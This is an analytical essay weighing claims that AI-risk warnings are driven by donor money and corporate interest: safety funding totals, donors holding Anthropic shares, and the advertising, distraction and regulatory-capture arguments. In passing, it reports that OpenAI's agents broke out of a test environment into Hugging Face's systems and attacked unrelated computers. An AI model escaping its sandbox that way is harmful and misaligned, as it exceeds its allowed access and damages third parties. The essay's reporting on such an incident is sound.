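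In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI endangers humanity, and the bootleggers are mainly executives who want rules that keep out competitors. But he thought some apparent Baptists were bootleggers too, probably including anyone who takes a salary or grants "to foster AI panic", such as AI safety researchers at universities and activist groups. He also argued that alarm can bring status, because a scientist who confesses that his invention might end the world is also telling people how important the invention is, without seeming to boast.

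Counting salaried advocates as bootleggers changes Yandle's theory. A bootlegger profits from the law, whereas an advocate is paid to campaign for it and might have to find other work if the campaign succeeded. Like the staff of a cancer charity or a taxpayers' association, the advocate therefore has a reason to keep believing that the problem is serious. But Baptist ministers also drew salaries, so a salary alone doesn't make someone a bootlegger. Yandle's theory also doesn't depend on whether drinking on Sundays was harmful, so even if it described AI advocates perfectly, it wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous.

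Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related charge in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She argued that predicting human-level AI soon brings in more money than predicting it late, because people seeking large sums must claim their projects are worth it, and AI projects are worth more if AI is close. She gave the example of the Human Brain Project, which won more than a billion euros from the European Union after its founder predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. She also described an AI organisation that expected human-level AI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help somebody build it sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

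Taylor was writing about AI timelines rather than extinction, but donors who expect AI soon have more reason to give now. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors, lists as its first reason for giving more and faster that many experts now expect transformative AI earlier than they used to. So short timelines did attract money, as Taylor thought. But they have also been more accurate than long ones. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive and once a sceptic about its AI work, admitted in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected human-level AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

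David Sacks turned the charge into a political slogan in 2025, while he was the White House's adviser on AI. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured by what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His claim is about the amplification of warnings, so it could be true even if every advocate is honest. But it fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worried more about AI's immediate harms than about catastrophe. If donors had manufactured the distrust by paying for warnings of extinction, we would expect extinction to be the public's main worry.

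### What is in the $2.879 billion

Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology and has spent years mapping groups concerned with AI risk. By 2025 she had documented hundreds of organisations that wanted advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors connected to effective altruism: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

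In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new total of $2.879 billion. The table compares its five parts with figures from the funders and from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an August 2026 digest for people seeking grants.

| Funder | Weiss-Blatt's total | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $2.034 billion | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2 million | not listed | not listed |
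| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216 million | $34 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $112.4 million | about $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | $10 million | about $20 million |

Weiss-Blatt's total combines past grants, transfers between affiliated organisations and commitments for 2026. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Those three years come to about $1.52 billion, which leaves roughly $515 million of Coefficient's share of the total for 2015 to 2023 and for AI work outside those programmes. If Weiss-Blatt counted the whole of the expected 2026 sum, about half of Coefficient's share is money it had not yet fully committed.

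Funders can also take years to pay what they promise. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $22.7 million payment from Coefficient in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the $68 million and presumably the first instalment, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

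The definition of AI safety makes just as much difference, so a critic could quote accurate figures that leave readers with very different impressions. For 2025 alone, Coefficient reported $157 million for technical AI safety and $351 million for the wider set of programmes. The bulletin's compiler added up Coefficient's public grants and got about $400 million. Coefficient's giving to all causes came to more than $1 billion.

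The figures for smaller funders raise similar problems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, allocated $34.33 million in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of that went to AI, and some of the rest went to biosecurity, fertility and longevity. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also gives to animal welfare. Schmidt Sciences' $30 million combines a $10 million programme announced for 2025 with the bulletin's figure of $20 million for 2026. The 2026 figure is an estimate because the foundation had not published a total.

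Transfers between affiliates matter most for the Future of Life Institute, which got most of its wealth from Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency. When a charity moves part of its endowment to a sister organisation, its tax return shows a grant, even though no outside researcher or campaigner has received any money. In a post preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the institute's $665 million endowment. Including it raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. These are a fair measure of what the movement could spend, but they include money it had not spent.

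Regranting causes double counting too. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own. If Coefficient gave BlueDot $1 million and BlueDot passed on $400,000, a list of all grants would add up to $1.4 million. The bulletin's compiler warned readers about such overlaps but didn't think they changed the overall picture.

These problems make the total imprecise rather than wrong. Subtracting all of the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026 would still leave nearly $1.9 billion. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, made a much less defensible estimate. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's account of the group's report, which described a network centred on Coefficient that had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in public pledges. Pixel Envy's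 writer called the Post's presentation deceptive. Coefficient had given away only about $7 billion since 2014, on everything from malaria to housing policy, so the $5.9 billion cannot measure its spending on AI. The Bull Moose report's own figure for donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations was $611 million, about a tenth as much.

The evidence that the money is concentrated is stronger than the evidence for any particular total. Coefficient accounts for about 71 percent of Weiss-Blatt's figure. The bulletin, compiled to help applicants rather than accuse anyone, gives numbers for 2025 that add up to about $550 million, with 72 percent from Coefficient. Most of Coefficient's own money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that other donors provided over $200 million in 2025, or about a fifth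 of the total. Organisations with several funders often have the same ones. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), which announced commitments to the research group, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's principal supporters. On the bulletin's figures, Coefficient's share should fall to about 56 percent in 2026, mainly because the compiler estimated that Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, would move $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million. Both estimates are rough. The one for Longview doubles the amount it moved in the first half of the year.

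Donors with good reasons to fear AI would also spend a lot of money on it, so the scale and concentration of the funding are not evidence that anybody is lying or mistaken. The timing also makes it hard to argue that the money created the belief. Coefficient began funding the field in 2015, when few philanthropists took the subject seriously, and did most of its spending there after Hinton and Bengio had issued their warnings. Later money can keep people in the field and attract new ones, but it can't explain why the first people joined.

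The same donors also spend heavily on malaria and other global health problems, and nobody treats that spending as evidence that the problems are invented. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put Coefficient's commitments to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion over three years. A critic can fairly reply that the World Health Organization counts malaria deaths (about 610,000 in 2024) whatever Coefficient pays its grantees. There is no such count for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and many of the people who estimate its probability depend on the same few donors. It is therefore important to find out whether funding changes what researchers conclude, which requires evidence about their research as well as their income.

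### How grants become public arguments

Donations can affect public debate only if someone uses them to make arguments, and critics first traced this in detail in Washington. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. The critics in his article feared that these fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and push them towards licensing rules that suited the largest companies. Horizon denied steering the fellows' work.

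Horizon followed a model similar to that of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Congressional offices rarely have enough technical staff, so they welcome an expert who costs them nothing. But the arrangement favours subjects with rich donors. If nobody pays for fellows who specialise in algorithmic discrimination, an office may end up with an expert on dangerous AI and none on biased AI, even if no fellow pushes an opinion. Donors can influence which subjects think tanks cover in much the same way. Politico also reported that RAND, a research institute that advised on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

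Philanthropic money has more recently gone to journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI inside established newsrooms for up to two years. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, listed placements at Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News, TIME and others, and calculated the price per story in its title. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) connected Tarbell's backers with Anthropic. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that another nonprofit close to the AI safety movement planned to spend that amount on coverage of AI.

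Tarbell says that its donors have no say in what its journalists write, and that the newsrooms edit the stories. That addresses the suspicion that donors dictate copy, but the funding can still affect which subjects get covered, because an editor who can have an AI reporter for free but must pay for a housing reporter will run more stories about AI. The Dossier divided the grants by the number of articles, which gives a cost per story but doesn't show whether the stories are slanted. Showing a slant would require comparing the fellows' stories with those of colleagues who cover the same subject on an ordinary salary.

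Some groups reach the public directly by paying online creators to talk about existential risk. The Washington Post's Nitasha Tiku investigated these campaigns in April 2026. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarised her findings and named three of the organisations involved: the British nonprofit ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation. Their messages were about superintelligence subjugating or destroying humanity, not about lost jobs.

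The charge of insincerity is more plausible against paid video creators than against researchers. A researcher who has written about AI risk since 2010 didn't adopt the view to get a 2026 grant. A creator who normally reviews kitchen gadgets, and makes one video about extinction for a fee, may have no settled opinion at all. Viewers who know about the payment can allow for it, as they do with other sponsored videos. The groups that commission the videos may still believe the message, and public health agencies and political parties also routinely hire popular people to spread theirs. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that some safety money also went into the 2026 election campaigns. The AI industry was spending on politics too.

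### Careers, salaries and standing

A steady income may influence people more than a single grant does. Coefficient's funding of a training programme called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) shows how donors helped create a profession. The first grant, $250,000 in 2019, went to what was then a side project by Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

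An acceptance rate that low also confers status. A student who wins a place gains mentors, colleagues and a good chance of a job, all within a community that takes existential risk seriously. The community is small enough for its funders and grantees to know one another well. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had recently joined MATS as a research manager. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. None of this is improper in itself, but someone who loudly rejected the risk argument would be disagreeing with friends and former colleagues as well as a funder.

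Pay is easier to check than status, because American charities must list the compensation of their officers and best-paid employees in a public tax return called Form 990. People's incentive to do a job depends on what they could earn elsewhere, but critics often compare high salaries at advocacy groups with the average wage. Berger wrote that some people whom Coefficient tries to recruit could earn "millions of dollars a year" doing safety work at large AI companies. Coefficient doesn't intend to match that, although it has encouraged its grantees to ask for bigger budgets to pay higher salaries.

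The financial incentive therefore depends on the person. A machine learning expert who takes a job at a safety charity probably gives up a great deal of money, so greed is a poor explanation. A recent public policy graduate or a freelance journalist has fewer lucrative alternatives, and a two-year fellowship on AI risk may well be their best offer. If money draws people towards the risk argument, it should draw communicators and policy staff more than engineers, a distinction Andreessen did not make.

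### Donors who own shares in Anthropic

Most recently, critics have charged that the people who pay for warnings about AI also own part of an AI company. Several of the largest donors invested early in Anthropic. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists Anthropic's first two major rounds among Macroscopic's past investments. Moskovitz also invested.

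Kevin Bass (2026) built the most sweeping version of the argument on Moskovitz's shares. By his account, Moskovitz put them into the Good Ventures foundation, where they were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and where they now make up most of the portfolio. He reasoned in the following steps:

1. Good Ventures is the main source of money for a network of AI safety organisations.
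2. This network includes METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.
3. If Anthropic grows, the network gets richer, and if Anthropic fails, many of its members may fail too.
4. They therefore cannot afford to harm Anthropic, and their warnings grow louder as the company grows, whatever the facts about AI.

The third step is partly right, because safety groups have more to spend when Anthropic's shares rise, but Bass exaggerated their dependence. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has directed came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, so its grantees existed before Anthropic's shares were worth much. METR is not literally "on Anthropic's payroll," as Bass described it, because a grant from an investor's foundation is not a payment from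 the company. Because a foundation owns the shares, a rise in their price gives Moskovitz more to donate rather than more to spend on himself. Coefficient has also promised future equity from its own AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys bed nets, as the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced.

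The fourth step is weaker, because some of these donors pay for campaigns that could cost Anthropic a lot of money. An investor who cared only about the value of his Anthropic shares would not do that. Tallinn's published grant priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches. Bass could answer that regulation protects established companies from new competitors. That is plausible for a licensing scheme, which Anthropic could afford to comply with more easily than a small rival, but much less plausible for a speed limit or a veto, which would hold back the largest developers first.

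The link between safety funding and company valuations will soon become much stronger. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued at $112 billion at the listing price. The company plans to put another 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees also intend to donate, though most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together held about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, all causes combined would receive $37 billion a year. The bulletin's compiler expected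 total AI safety funding of under $2 billion in 2026, so a twentieth of that $37 billion would roughly double it.

Coefficient will probably handle much of the new money. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* called it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argued that AI companies should not regulate themselves and that somebody has to examine them before governments are ready to do it. One such examination took place in July 2026, when OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate after its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood could send its chief scientist for six days partly because Coefficient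 had given it $36.6 million the previous November.

TNW accepted that the investigation was useful but pointed out that if AI shares crash, the budget for examining AI companies will shrink just when, in TNW's view, the case for examining them is getting stronger. Safety groups went through something similar in 2022, when FTX collapsed and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, stopped paying. Some grantees had to return money they had already received. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that many organisations still had FTX in mind, though one donor noted that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares.

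Grantmakers inside the movement discuss this dependence openly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that both Tallinn and Moskovitz had much of their wealth tied up in AI, and asked how likely the leading companies were to lose 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because it would probably mean that AI had stalled and the danger was less urgent. This is the opposite of TNW's view, and which is right depends on the cause of the crash. Shares could fall because the technology had stopped improving, which would leave more time for safety research. They could also fall because of high interest rates or a price war while the technology kept improving, and researchers would then lose funding when they most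 needed it.

A donor's shares in a company are most problematic when the donor also funds ratings of that company. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' safety practices, including Anthropic's, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledged that SaferAI had issued three downgrades, which suggests its ratings were not simply friendly. But the blog compared the arrangement to medicine, where an institute that evaluated a drug while taking money from an early investor in the manufacturer would have to disclose the connection whether or not its findings were favourable. SaferAI has published no policy on conflicts of interest, and no regulator requires one.

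## The case that AI companies profit from talk of extinction

Other critics say that AI companies profit directly from warnings about AI, whereas donors who hold Anthropic shares gain only indirectly, when the warnings help the company. They argue that talk of extinction advertises the companies' products, draws attention away from the harm those products already do, and leads governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The accusation spread widely in September 2026, when Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down while his company, Anthropic, was preparing a record stock market listing.

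### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, five days after Coxon resigned. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

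He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access, but said the other steps needed the cooperation of the industry and of governments.

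Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman both supported the call and that OpenAI was postponing its listing to 2027. Musk's support was surprising because only days earlier he had called the uproar over Coxon's resignation a "psy op" (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*). Anthropic did not postpone its own listing, and filed its prospectus on 26 October.

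### Danger as advertising

The advertising argument has four steps:

1. An executive warns that the company's AI may soon be able to destroy civilisation.
2. Listeners infer that the AI must be extraordinarily capable.
3. Investors pay more for the company, and businesses buy its products, because the abilities that would make AI dangerous would also make it useful.
4. The executive seems responsible for having issued the warning, so customers trust the company more than its competitors.

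The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* applied this argument to "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI that Amodei published in January 2026. The article called the essay a pitch deck, the slides a start-up shows to investors. It argued that calling AI the most consequential technology in history alarms the public and excites investors. Presenting Anthropic as the responsible developer, in this reading, is a moral claim that also sets the company apart from its competitors, and warning that China is catching up makes investing seem patriotic. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion 17 days after Amodei published the essay.

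Quartz also read the essay as "a positioning statement" and counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei used the phrase to describe the threat of millions of AI systems cleverer than Nobel laureates working together at machine speed. A company considering replacing its analysts with software might see those same abilities as reasons to buy.

The 17-day gap is weak evidence that the essay helped to raise the money. Investors usually negotiate a funding round of that size for weeks or months, so they had probably seen Anthropic's accounts and begun talks before Amodei published the essay. By early 2026 they could also judge the products by their sales. A warning helps a company with no products yet, such as OpenAI in 2015, more than one with billions of dollars in revenue.

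Share prices have moved in both directions after warnings. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares opened about 7 percent higher, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At the $1.5 trillion listing valuation, that rise would be worth about $105 billion. But rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic's AI had found new ways to defeat encryption. Investors may have been responding to those, to the prospect of lighter competition, or to news unrelated to safety.

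The prospectus is a better test, because Anthropic wrote it for investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the prospectus's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

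American companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, since shareholders can sue over risks left out, so the mention of extinction may not be an attempt to sell shares. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes existential risk very seriously, examined the whole document in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the headlines. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thought the company wanted to seem as normal as possible while still claiming a grand mission. If Anthropic's executives thought that fear of extinction sold shares, the prospectus was their best chance to use it, and by his account they made little use of it.

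Amodei does say that a reputation for safety has commercial value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that such practices sometimes attracted customers too. He thinks this benefits the world because competitors then copy the practice. He is also admitting that the fourth step of the advertising argument is partly true. Still, the reputation comes from what Anthropic does about the danger, and it can be lost. Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the first day of trading more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

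### Distraction from present harms

Critics who say talk of extinction distracts from present harms often add that AI companies benefit from the distraction. Regulating discrimination, deepfakes or pollution from data centres would cost the companies money now. While politicians discuss a future catastrophe, executives can claim that only they understand the technology well enough to prevent it, and offer voluntary commitments in place of laws.

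In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that monitors automated decision-making, compared AI companies' talk of extinction with how other industries have handled the dangers of their products. He began with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where the heads of several cigarette companies decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. In a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube were still arguing that the evidence was too weak to blame those companies' products for addiction. The nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. He argued that AI executives found a new method, talking about enormous future dangers instead of disputing the evidence of present ones.

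Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a change in what politicians meant by "AI risk". American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the one-sentence extinction statement, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril wrote that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. He also pointed out that Musk and other executives had called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them had observed it.

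But between 2021 and September 2023, OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Hinton and Bengio announced that they had changed their minds. Politicians would probably have started talking about extreme risks even if every AI executive had kept quiet. The final AI Act also included special duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not. Those duties fall on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so if the executives were trying to escape the Act, talking about powerful and dangerous models was a poor way to do it.

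The comparison with tobacco also raises a difficulty for Kayser-Bril. Cigarette companies denied that smoking was dangerous because admitting it would have lost them customers and lawsuits. By his own account, no industry had ever tried exaggerating the danger of its product instead. AI companies may have invented a new strategy, but they may also have departed from usual corporate behaviour because some of their leaders believed what they were saying. Kayser-Bril doubted that there had been a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza, and thought it more likely that the chief executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

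Lennard argued in The Intercept that, whatever the chief executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the known harms of AI. She found the timing suspicious because the September warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Her claim that the warnings are convenient is much easier to defend than a claim that the companies planned the distraction, but it also explains less. Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face incident account for the timing at least as well as the politics of data centres do. The warnings also distract from present harms only if people who hear them care less about those harms, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find this effect in their survey experiments.

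### Rules that suit the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when rules that should restrain established companies end up serving them. Ough summarised how critics think it works here, and the steps are roughly these:

1. AI companies alarm the public about superintelligence.
2. Alarmed voters demand regulation.
3. The leading companies use their expertise and political connections to shape the rules.
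4. The rules make it so expensive to experiment with new models that nobody else can compete.

The fourth step depends on how costs vary with the size of a company. Suppose a law requires audits, security measures and legal work costing $10 million a year. A company that spends $2 billion a year on training models would pay an extra 0.5 percent, while a start-up that spends $20 million would pay an extra 50 percent and might give up. If the cost rises in proportion to spending, both pay the same percentage and the law gives the larger company no advantage. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Scott Alexander estimated that safety regulations add at most 1 to 2 percent to training costs. That would be trivial for everyone if it held for small developers too, but an average taken from the largest companies is weak evidence of what smaller ones would pay.

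Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, made the most careful version of the capture argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepted that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he objected that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei could revise any that got in the company's way. For example, requiring all companies to adopt testing that Anthropic already does would cost its competitors more than it cost Anthropic. Karpf also thought Amodei's fear clearly came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

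Karpf was particularly doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but Karpf replied that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and they may go easy on a company they hope to join. If they earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from funders who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf thought the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in 2001.

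Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 and supported one in 2026, a change that either sincere concern or commercial interest could explain. He wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thought "slowing down" to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023, and a pause would have kept it there. By September 2026, as Karpf observed, Anthropic was winning.

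The suspicion grew when companies asked for protection from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) was just as critical, calling the request "a ruse", and proposed a different way to organise talks about safety.

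Some subscribers had already sued four AI companies, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. According to a summary by the Substack writer Amee Vanderpool, the complaint relied mainly on the public replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave to Amodei on the day he published his essay. It also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

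Competitive pressure makes it hard to infer a motive from a request to slow down together. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, but if all of them slow down, each keeps its place and spends less on training. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, so even a brief slowdown might save a great deal. A cartel would want such an agreement, and so would people who sincerely thought that the race might kill everyone. Amodei's statement that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" is consistent with either motive.

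The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of its purpose than the request for one. A cartel would want its members to set the limits, keep the terms private and exclude newcomers, while an agreement designed for safety would need independent inspectors, public terms and exceptions for small developers whose models pose little danger.

### Whether the leaders invented their fears

In October 2026 Alexander answered all three arguments, calling them "clearly false". He replied in part that experts who don't work for AI companies are just as worried, citing Hinton, Bengio and a survey of mostly academic researchers. This shows that executives didn't invent the danger and that a journalist who distrusts them can ask someone else, but executives may still gain by repeating it. Similarly, dentists who have never worked for a toothpaste company warn about tooth decay, and toothpaste companies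 still use it in advertisements to sell their products.

Alexander also wrote that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That has been true of Hinton only since 2023, when he left Google after a decade there. The slip barely weakens the argument, because Hinton resigned to speak freely, which suggests that working for a large company made it harder to issue warnings.

Alexander's other main reply was that the leaders had the same fears before they had companies to promote. Amodei's 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky's institute runs to 62 pages. In July 2017, when Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped the growing number of organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. Alexander also drew on the New Yorker's account of Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer whom Amodei hired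 that year as an adviser. Hedley proposed that OpenAI avoid an arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. As Hedley remembered it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the plan would help the company raise money and win.

The 2017 evidence is more useful than the 2013 transcript for judging the September essay. Amodei's 2026 plan, in which companies coordinate first and governments later, is close to what he and Hedley were discussing in 2017, before Anthropic existed. He therefore didn't devise the idea to help sell its shares. But he could have chosen when to publish it with the listing in mind, and the details that Karpf criticised are new.

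Sam Altman's record is less reassuring. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June, he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and an optimistic essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Two years later, he supported Amodei's call to slow down.

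Altman may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, but his statements also fit a commercial explanation. Fear may have helped a new laboratory attract donors and idealistic researchers, while reassurance later suited a company selling software to businesses and negotiating with regulators. If so, the commercial value of warnings depends on a company's stage of growth, and Alexander's evidence about early beliefs can't show what a warning is worth today. Even if a warning was profitable, the speaker may have believed it, just as a doctor may sincerely recommend a vaccine she earns money from selling.

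### Whether the plot would make sense

Alexander also argued that these corporate plots, if they existed, would be "incredibly dumb". The behaviour of other technology executives supports him. If talk of extinction were good for business, most of them would probably have tried it, but for years they played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical and answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

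This evidence counts heavily against a conspiracy by "Big Tech" as a whole. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, and Amazon later invested billions in Anthropic, so their leaders would have shared in any profit from frightening people. The evidence counts less against a claim about the leading laboratories alone, because companies have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and would lose sales if they slowed down. Meta gave away its models for years, and rules against doing so would have hurt it. A leading laboratory that sells only its models has more to gain from rules that hold its competitors back.

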